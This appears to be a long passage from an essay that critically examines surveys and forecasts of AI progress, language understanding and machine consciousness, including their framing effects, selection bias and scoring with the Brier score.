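Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because they thought that any definition might settle the question in advance and that some respondents would object to whichever one they chose. They told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3–5% marked them as ill-posed.

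This was a reasonable way to find out how the field talks, but it makes the 51% hard to interpret. Two researchers could agree about everything a future model will be able to do and still give opposite answers, because only one of them thinks good performance is enough for understanding. The survey can't separate disagreement about machines from disagreement about what "understanding" means.

The even split also depends on who answered. Of the respondents, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Americans were much more likely to agree with the text-only statement (61%) than Europeans (31%). Reweighting the sample so that Americans made up 35% would reduce overall agreement to about 45%. Men were also more likely to agree than women (58% to 37%), but the sample had about the same proportion of men as the field.

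Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. Their average guess for text-only understanding, 49%, was close to the actual figure. But they guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and only 17% did. A forecaster who relies on her impression of what most researchers believe could therefore be badly wrong, even about her own field.

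### The two statements that used "plausible"

Two other statements in the survey used "plausible" or "plausibly". Seventy-three percent of respondents agreed that automation by AI could plausibly lead to social changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Thirty-six percent agreed that it is plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

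The 36% is the share of respondents who called a catastrophe plausible, and we can't infer from it how likely they thought one was. Each respondent had to decide whether their own probability was high enough to call "plausible", and the survey recorded neither the probability nor the threshold. If those who agreed gave catastrophe a 2% chance and the others gave it 0.1%, the average would be about 0.8%. If the two groups instead gave it 50% and 20%, the average would be about 31%. The survey result would be 36% in both cases. It would also be 36% if every respondent gave catastrophe a 5% chance and they disagreed only about whether 5% is plausible.

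Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and the 36% combines the first two. Someone who weakly agreed may have thought the chance of a catastrophe was small, or may have been unsure what the statement meant. The statement also contains two hedges, since it is "plausible" that AI "could" cause a catastrophe. If people had read both words in their weakest sense, almost everyone should have agreed.

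Some of those who disagreed may still have been quite worried about AI. Several respondents commented that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed with a milder one. Others objected to saying that AI makes "decisions", because they attribute everything a system does to human choices. Michael and colleagues conclude that more than 36% of respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects.

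When Michael and colleagues compare the two results, they describe the 73% as people who "expect revolutionary societal change", but a respondent could have agreed that such change was plausible while giving it a 10% chance.

Together, the two answers imply that at least 37% of respondents called the economic upheaval plausible but not the catastrophe. If they meant the same thing by "plausible" both times, they thought the upheaval was more likely. But people who let the stakes affect what they call plausible may have meant something different each time.

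### Opinions on understanding after ChatGPT

The 2022 results show what researchers thought before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after the survey closed. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. From a list of 13 abilities and other properties, respondents ticked those they thought current systems based on language models lacked. 36% ticked language understanding, which each respondent defined for themselves. Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split in 2022.

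Opinion probably did shift, but these two figures don't show by how much. Leaving an ability unticked on a list of what a system lacks is weak evidence that a respondent thinks the system has it. For example, 47% of respondents did not tick "embodiment" as lacking, though ChatGPT plainly has no body. The survey therefore doesn't show that 64% thought chatbots understood language.

By late 2024 the leading chatbots could process images, so it may be fairer to compare the 36% with the third of respondents who, in 2022, denied that even models that learn from more than text could understand language. The two shares are nearly the same, but the 2022 statement was about what some model might one day do, while the later question was about systems already in use, so researchers could still have become less sceptical.

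Højer and colleagues also asked about intelligence. About 29% of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 40% agreed that future systems based on similar technology would be. When respondents picked intelligent things from a list, language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Like the 2022 survey, this one gave no date for the future systems, so a respondent could have had 2026 or 2060 in mind.

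Opinions varied with seniority and research goals. About 56% of students called then-current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Researchers who were trying to build intelligent technology were also more likely than others to think it already existed. Their work may have taught them something others had missed, or they may have chosen that goal because they already thought it was within reach. The survey results fit either explanation. The respondents also had not seen the much more capable models of 2026.

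### When AI researchers and the public expect subjective experience

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about when AI systems might have subjective experience. The researchers had all published in leading conferences or journals. The questionnaire used "subjective experience" broadly, to cover perceptions as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain.

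Each respondent answered one of two versions of the forecasting questions. In the fixed-date version, respondents estimated the chance of an AI system with subjective experience existing in each of three years, 2024, 2034 and 2100. In the fixed-probability version, they gave the years in which that chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows the median answers in the November 2026 version of the paper.

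| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance in 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance in 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The median researcher thought it very unlikely that any AI system had experiences in 2024, but gave a 25% chance that one would by 2034. Greenblatt used the same figure as an example of what "only plausible" means. Researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2034 ranging from 5% to 60%.

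In an earlier question in the same survey, researchers gave separate dates for several mental capacities. On average, they gave later dates for the capacity to have good or bad experiences than for subjective experience in general, so a survey about sentience in the narrow sense would probably produce somewhat later dates.

### Why the two versions disagree

The two versions of the question produced different estimates for 2100. Researchers who were given years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 70% for conscious AI by 2100, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years gave a median year of 2100 for a 90% chance. The most likely reason is that the second group could not answer "never", so anyone who thought there was a 30% chance that conscious AI would never exist had no accurate year to give for 90%.

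A separate question asked both researchers and the public for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. The median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, and the averages were higher, at 29% and 37%. So about half the public gave "never" at least a 25% chance, which rules out a 90% chance that such a system will exist by any year. Yet the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, earlier than the researchers'. Many respondents must have contradicted themselves because the question about the 90% chance required them to give a year.

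Dreksler and colleagues also excluded any answer of the year 9999 or later. This was a sensible way to remove nonsense answers, but it may also have removed answers from some people who meant "never". They warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier and less reliable.

In the near term, the versions differ in the opposite direction. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers to estimate a probability for any year. On these curves, the median chance of conscious AI by 2034 was 30% among researchers who answered by date and about 12% among those who answered by probability.

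This looks like a *framing effect*, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers even though its content stays the same. The paper reports no significant difference between the versions, but that test compared only the years in which people's curves reach 50%, which is about where the curves from the two versions cross. The wording can therefore more than double the ten-year probability while barely changing the median date. One possible explanation is that people who are unsure tend to choose percentages near the middle of the scale, whereas a question asking for the year with a 10% chance offers no such middle.

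### Forecasts from people who study digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed a much smaller and more specialised group of 67 people in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including brain simulations as well as AI systems. But they asked participants to count only digital minds whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly things can go for them, is at least roughly as great as a typical human's. A computer with the inner life of a mouse would presumably not count. This event is broader than the one Dreksler and colleagues asked about because it includes brain simulations, but narrower because of the welfare condition. Caviola and Saad think participants might have given higher probabilities without that condition.

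Participants gave a median probability of 4.5% that a digital mind would exist by the end of 2025, the year of the survey. The median rose to 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. Participants gave a median probability of 73% that anyone will ever create a digital mind, and 90% that digital minds are possible in principle.

All the other figures depend heavily on the 90% probability that computers can be conscious. It leaves only 10% for the biological objection and every other reason to think they can't. Someone who thinks the biological objection is 50% likely to be right could agree with the participants about technology and still put the chance of a digital mind at no more than 50% for any date.

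In their written comments, participants most often mentioned one obstacle to creating digital minds, a catastrophe such as human extinction. Those who allowed for this would have given higher probabilities if they had assumed no such catastrophe. Many also tied their dates to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which most expected before digital minds. Since the survey, forecasts for artificial general intelligence have moved earlier, at least among groups such as the AI Futures Project, so the same participants might well give earlier dates for digital minds today.

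One participant took a lower bound of 0.1% for 2030 from Sebo and Long's deliberately sceptical calculation. If several participants had borrowed numbers from the same papers, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Who chose to answer

Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, and AI safety and policy organisations. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, the online forum LessWrong or similar communities, which tend to take conscious AI seriously. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. One participant expected this to raise the digital-minds researchers' figures when predicting colleagues' answers.

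The results for 2040 fit that expectation. The median was 50.5% among the 18 researchers who specialise in digital minds and 50% among the 18 experts on AI research and policy. It was 35% among the 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Seven people are too few to show what forecasters in general believe, but the overall median of 40% depends on how many people from each group took part.

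Selection bias of this kind can be large. Suppose 20% of researchers in a field think there is a 60% chance of conscious machines by 2050, and the other 80% think there is a 10% chance. The field's average estimate is 20% and its median is 10%. If 30% of the first group answer a survey and only 5% of the second group do, 60% of the replies will come from the first group. The average in the survey will be 40% and the median will be 60%, even if everyone answers honestly.

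Caviola and Saad point out that people who already care about digital minds may seek out these communities, which may then act as an echo chamber. People may also become more concerned because they have studied the question longer and found good arguments, so their interest doesn't make them wrong. A survey taken at a single time can't show which of these happened.

Dreksler and colleagues dealt with selection bias better. Their invitations said only that the survey was about AI, so nobody could accept or refuse because of their views on machine consciousness. Still, only 6.2% of the researchers invited ended up in the sample, and people willing to spend half an hour on a survey about AI for a $50 voucher may have different views from those who aren't. Michael and colleagues had a similar response rate, but their survey was less protected against bias because they advertised it openly, and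 37% of respondents heard about it on Twitter.

### Whether the respondents know the answer

Respondents in both surveys on subjective experience gave a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad call their estimates "remarkably similar" to the earlier ones, though they advise caution because the events differ. Caviola also worked on both surveys, and Chalmers helped design the first and took part in the second. More importantly, the American public gave the same answer. People who have very little idea might also choose a round probability and a round year, so the agreement between the three groups is weak evidence that 2050 is about right.

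A newer survey suggests that people who study consciousness may be more sceptical. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers collected 247 responses through two consciousness conferences in 2025. Their survey was mainly about infants, but one question asked which groups have some conscious members. Only 6% of respondents selected current AI systems, and 39% selected future ones. These figures are hard to compare with a median probability of 73% that someone will eventually create a digital mind, because the conference question gave no date and had no option for undecided respondents. Someone who gave future AI a 45% chance of being conscious would probably have left the box empty.

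Researchers' opinions are evidence about a date only if the researchers know something relevant to it. If they would say "50% by 2050" whether or not machines will be conscious by then, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their answer is evidence only about what researchers believe.

AI researchers who work on memory or robotics have knowledge relevant to the first half of Chalmers's forecast, which is whether systems with the features he listed will exist. But nobody learns from training neural networks whether conscious experience depends on metabolism. Researchers' and the public's forecasts were also similar, which suggests that technical knowledge made little difference to the answers, though researchers were clearly less inclined to say "never".

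It is less clear who knows whether such systems would be conscious. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has experiences, AI researchers rated neuroscientists and psychologists about as highly as technical AI experts, and philosophers of mind somewhat lower. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle whether AI can have subjective experience, partly because researchers are still uncertain about some human cases, such as patients with disorders of consciousness. If that is right, a survey of specialists mostly shows which theories are popular among them. This can still help a forecaster divide her credence among the theories, but it doesn't establish which one is true.

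A better survey would put these two questions to different people. AI researchers could estimate the chance that a system with senses, a lasting memory, stable goals and a model of itself will exist by 2036, and consciousness researchers could estimate the chance that such a system would have experiences. If the first group said 80% and the second said 30%, the combined forecast for such a system would be 24%. Each group would answer a question closer to its own work, and a reader who distrusted the 30% could replace it and keep the 80%.

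## How past predictions turned out

The Brier score can mark a whole set of forecasts as well as a single one. With n forecasts, where each p is a stated probability and each o is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, it is

[(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave an 80% chance that within seven years a machine would answer factual questions better than an expert, a 30% chance that one would write a bestselling novel, and a 60% chance that one would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant. If only the question-answering machine arrived, the squared differences between her forecasts and the outcomes are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and her score is their average, about 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Most of her score comes from the laundry forecast, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

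Calling an event plausible doesn't give it a specific probability, so whoever scores the prediction has to choose one. Suppose "plausible" means a chance of at least 10%, and a rival forecaster says there is no chance. If the event doesn't happen, the rival gave that outcome a probability of 1, and the person who called the event plausible gave it at most 0.9. If "plausible" meant exactly 10%, the result favours the rival by only 1 to 0.9, so someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now be about 53% confident in the rival.

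Twenty failures are stronger evidence against the person who said 10%. If twenty independent events each have a 10% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. A listener who began evenly split between that person and a rival who said 0% should now be about 89% confident in the rival. It takes 29 failures to bring the probability below 5%. But a single success would refute the rival, so a person who calls many things plausible risks little and needs only one of them to happen to be proved right over the rival.

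Saying "at least" also makes the speaker harder to prove wrong. If she privately meant 40% each time, the chance of all twenty predictions failing is about 1 in 27,000, and her record is terrible. But because she never gave a number, she can say afterwards that she meant 10%.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Only 95 included a usable date, usually for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

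The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. More than a third of the predictions placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, so the data did not support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

Their best-known claim was that experts did no better than anyone else. They compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones and found almost the same pattern of dates. They did not test accuracy directly, because the machine in question had not arrived. Instead, they inferred from this similarity that experts had no special insight.

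In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, found that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. The public data recorded how each person had reached a prediction, but not whether that person was an expert. It listed 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority", exactly the number of supposed experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had cited reasons on one occasion and relied on intuition on another. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong had probably misread the column.

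Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. For everyone else the share was 13%, and half of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The groups seem to differ, though the data are sparse. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that any group knew more.

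The spread of dates and the cluster around twenty years both remain after the correction. Because the dates are so spread out, most of the predictions must be wrong by a decade or more, whenever the machine arrives. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern as the rest. This finding is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made after 1950 could only have failed by 2012 if its horizon was fairly short, so some resemblance was inevitable.

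### The AI Impacts surveys

Predictions from people who chose to publish them are a poor sample of what a field believes. Grace and her colleagues have therefore surveyed AI researchers three times, inviting people who had published at leading conferences and, in 2023, in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later surveys and compares them with the first.

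| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance that machines beat people at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers also predicted when narrower milestones would become feasible, and 32 of these milestones appeared in all three rounds. About a third concern language, such as translating, transcribing speech and writing a history essay. A milestone counts as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. This makes the predictions harder to check, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it.

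The forecasts in the last two rows of the table should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the date for jobs 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about all jobs came after several about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. If the framing of the questions caused the gap, its effect is larger than most of the time horizons that people argue about.

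Like Dreksler and colleagues, Grace and colleagues used both fixed-date and fixed-probability questions. In 2023, the fixed-date answers implied a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 34 years, while the fixed-probability answers implied the same chance within 17 years. Dreksler and colleagues found that fixed-date questions gave earlier forecasts for the near term. Levermore (2023) compared the two versions of ten milestone questions from the 2016 round of Grace and colleagues' survey and found that the fixed-date version gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

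In one of their headline forecasts, the researchers gave a 10% chance in 2016 that machines would beat people at every task by 2025. Machines did not, but by the arithmetic above, we can learn almost nothing from that about whether 10% was a good estimate.

### Two gradings of the 2016 forecasts

The narrower milestones are a better test because there are 32 of them. In February 2023, Levermore scored the forecasts using the years by which the median researcher had given each milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. He judged that 10 had happened and that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26 or 0.27; he gives both figures) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29). Levermore concludes that the researchers did a fairly good job.

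The researchers predicted the number of milestones well, but it is less clear that they knew which ones would be reached. A forecaster who expected 9 of the 32 but had no idea which could have given each a 28% chance and scored about 0.22. As evidence that the researchers knew something about the order, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31. But he shuffled only once, and a shuffle is easy to beat because it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong events.

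Six milestones account for about 70% of the total penalty. These include transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions, all of which Levermore scored as 10% forecasts and counted as having happened. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities, which he thought unfair to the researchers, but the score stays at about 0.22 if straight lines are drawn between the three dates instead.

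Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same forecasts by checking whether each milestone arrived before or after the date by which the median researcher had given it a 50% chance of happening. By his count, the panel predicted six milestones too early and six too late. It was badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which it had been 90% sure a machine would master by then. He called the panel's accuracy "mind-boggling".

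Alexander and Levermore disagreed about whether some milestones had been reached. Alexander counted the high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, the year the panel had forecast, but Levermore did not count it. Alexander's tables also conflict, listing speech transcription as achieved in 2022 in one place and as not yet achieved in another.

Both gradings also gave good scores to forecasts that were far too late, because no one can tell that a date is too late until the event happens. The panel predicted that a machine would match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051, and that one would routinely produce publishable theorems in 2066. In early 2023 those looked like good forecasts, and each added only 0.01 to the total that Levermore averaged. After the advances in mathematics that Fleming described, both dates look decades too late. If a judge now counted the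 milestones as met, each forecast would add about 0.8.

### Why the 2022 panel looked worse

Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and a similar pool of researchers, and the forecasts look very inaccurate. Alexander found nine milestones that arrived earlier than the median forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, met five milestones at once. The panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years. It also predicted that a machine would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

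Alexander's explanation draws on Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about thirty years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. Researchers may have used stock timelines for narrower milestones too, such as three years for something that sounds easy and ten for something harder. If people always say "seven years" about history essays, that answer looks brilliant when given in 2016 but foolish when given in 2022.

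Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if they had just kept saying the milestone was the same number of years away, and it would have stayed put if they had been predicting a fixed date and had seen no new evidence.

The answers are suspiciously round, which supports Alexander. The median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016 and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022. But for eight milestones the median fell from ten years to five, which left their predicted dates almost unchanged, so a habit of giving round numbers can't be the whole explanation.

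For these eight, the later panel looks worse mainly because it answered later. For example, the 2016 panel expected machines to answer open-ended factual questions, such as why the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave, better than an expert by 2026. The 2022 panel said 2027, and Alexander dates the achievement to 2022. The two panels were therefore wrong by similar amounts, four and five years. But the 2022 panel predicted a five-year wait for something that was months away, while the 2016 panel's error is forgivable in a ten-year forecast and fell within the range its researchers had allowed.

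The 2016 panel had less skill than its grades suggest, and the 2022 panel did worse more because its timing was less lucky than because it had less skill. The 2022 panel still deserves some blame, because it had six more years of evidence and barely used it. Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought about the questions before. A researcher who works on robot arms may not follow poker programs, and only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had answered in 2016.

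Platt's law does not fit researchers' forecasts of when machines will beat people at every task. In the 2016 survey, researchers put a 50% chance of this 45 years away, but that fell to 38 years in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The best test is to ask the same people again, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did with 49 of the 2016 respondents in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, several times faster than Platt's law implies. However, the change was not statistically significant in such a small group, and a larger group of newly invited researchers gave a date of 2060.

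### The language milestones at the end of 2026

Ten years after the first survey, many of its median dates have passed. The table gives new grades for the eleven milestones most directly about language, based on the full wording of each question.

| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Judged in early 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | Met | Met |
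| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Met | Met |
| Give good answers to unsettled questions | 2026 | 2032 | Met | Met |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2025 | Judges differed | Met |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2027 | Judges differed | Met |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | Not met | Met |
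| Handle telephone banking as well as staff do | 2022 | 2027 | Not met | Judges could differ |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Not met | Judges could differ |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Not met | Judges could differ |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 2032 | Not met | Judges could differ |
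| Write a story good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 | 2032 | Not met | Judges could differ |

In ordinary use, today's leading models reach the six milestones marked "met", whatever one thinks this shows about understanding. Whether they have reached the other five depends on how a judge reads the wording. The banking system must not annoy customers more than human staff do, but there is no agreed way to measure annoyance. An expert listener must be unable to tell the machine's recording from a voice actor's, which is easier to achieve for one paragraph than for a whole audiobook. The question about subtitled films sets no standard for the translation. The one about a newly discovered language requires a machine to match a team of human experts, but newly discovered languages are rare. A story can be "good enough" for the bestseller list without reaching it, so a judge has to guess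 how it would sell.

These doubts greatly affect the score. Straight lines drawn between the dates that the 2016 panel gave for 10%, 50% and 90% imply that it expected about six of the eleven milestones to be feasible by now. A strict judge who counts only the six clear cases would find that the panel got the number exactly right, with a Brier score of 0.21. Also accepting telephone banking and reading aloud would give the panel an excellent 0.13. Accepting all eleven would give it 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

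The 2022 panel's forecasts were poor on any of these readings. Machines have already met at least six of the milestones, but only two of the panel's eleven median dates have passed.

### Forecasting sites and recent panels

People who practise forecasting may predict AI better than AI researchers do. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict thousands of events and earn points for accuracy, and the combined forecast gives more weight to people with good records. Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often something has happened before, but their advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as on all questions (0.88 points compared with 1.25). AI may be harder to predict, or the site's questions about it may have been harder.

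Its long-range AI forecasts have been much less steady. One question is when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes interpreting ambiguous sentences and holding a convincing conversation. The combined forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell sharply again in April 2022. These forecasts differ so much that they can't all have been good, whatever the answer turns out to be.

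One-year forecasts of test scores have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people, made around the start of 2025, with results at the end of the year.

| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
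| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Survey respondents predicted the mathematics score closely and most of the other test scores fairly closely, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold. They had some help on mathematics, since OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already raised the score to 24%. Most respondents found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates predicted the test scores just as well. Accurate predictions of test scores a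 year ahead are therefore little reason to prefer anyone's date for human-level AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accuracy. The panel's forecasts have often been too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one round in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and a later set may be harder.

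METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In late April and early May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest task any model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

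METR published another update in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, so his figure isn't directly comparable with the panel's forecasts. If the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time has grown at the same pace since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the experts' median. It would have passed eight hours in early October, which the median expert expected to happen in 2030.

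Good forecasters have made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year a model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time, and she gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But if the working week in METR's latest update also refers to a 50% success rate, the result is near the top of her range, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect that occasionally.

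The institute held an earlier tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters predicted long-term risks and nearer-term events. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) describes a retrospective, apparently of that tournament, which likewise found that both groups had systematically underestimated AI's progress on tests between 2022 and 2025.

The measurements behind these results are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the 50% figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut to the May result would put it at about two and a half hours, below all three medians. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady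 doubling time can therefore hide large differences in how much the models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Some of the panel's questions ask experts to predict what the panel will say, not a measured outcome. In one case, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario, then changed the wording after readers objected. The two claims differ because someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be certain that most would choose a slower one.

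### Selective memory, shared causes and small samples

People remember striking successes and forget the rest, including their own failures. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers mark them in random order, allowing two extra years for them to come true. Of the volunteers' marks, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one case and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions, but they were less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of his own record, which suggested that he was not learning from his mistakes.

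People can also remember a forecast as bolder than it was. Under the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, ten men were to spend two months on problems that included getting machines to use language. The organisers predicted only that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", yet people often cite the proposal as a classic example of overconfidence. Armstrong and colleagues judge its predictions very wrong, though reasonable given what the organisers knew. A more lenient reader could say that the quoted prediction was too vague to be proved wrong.

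Judgments of a prediction can also change over time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues called his predictions astonishingly prescient, but noted that he had pushed them too far. Twelve years later, his warning about difficulties still looks accurate, but his claim about ambiguity does not, at least judging by what machines can do.

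Outcomes that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent outcomes. When ChatGPT met five milestones at once, the 2022 panel's record gained five large errors, but the panel had missed only one development. The same applies to the twenty failed plausibility claims. If they fall into four groups of five, and the claims in each group succeed or fail together, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^4, or about 66%, instead of the 12% it would be if all twenty were independent. Twenty predictions that machines will understand language by twenty different dates can't be independent, since they all depend on the same research.

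Even if the outcomes were independent, 32 milestones would be too few to measure calibration well. In Levermore's scoring, the 2016 panel had given seven of them a 50% chance, and three happened. Seven tosses of a fair coin give between two and five heads about 88% of the time, so the result is consistent with both good calibration and moderate miscalibration. It would take at least a hundred independent forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose 50% events happen half the time from one whose 50% events happen 60% of the time.

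## Using tests to decide whether machines understand language

Forecasters can avoid some arguments about whether a forecast was right by naming in advance a test that a machine must pass by a stated date. But once a machine passes, people may no longer agree that the test measures understanding, as happened with Turing's imitation game and a set of puzzles about pronouns.

### Turing's two forecasts

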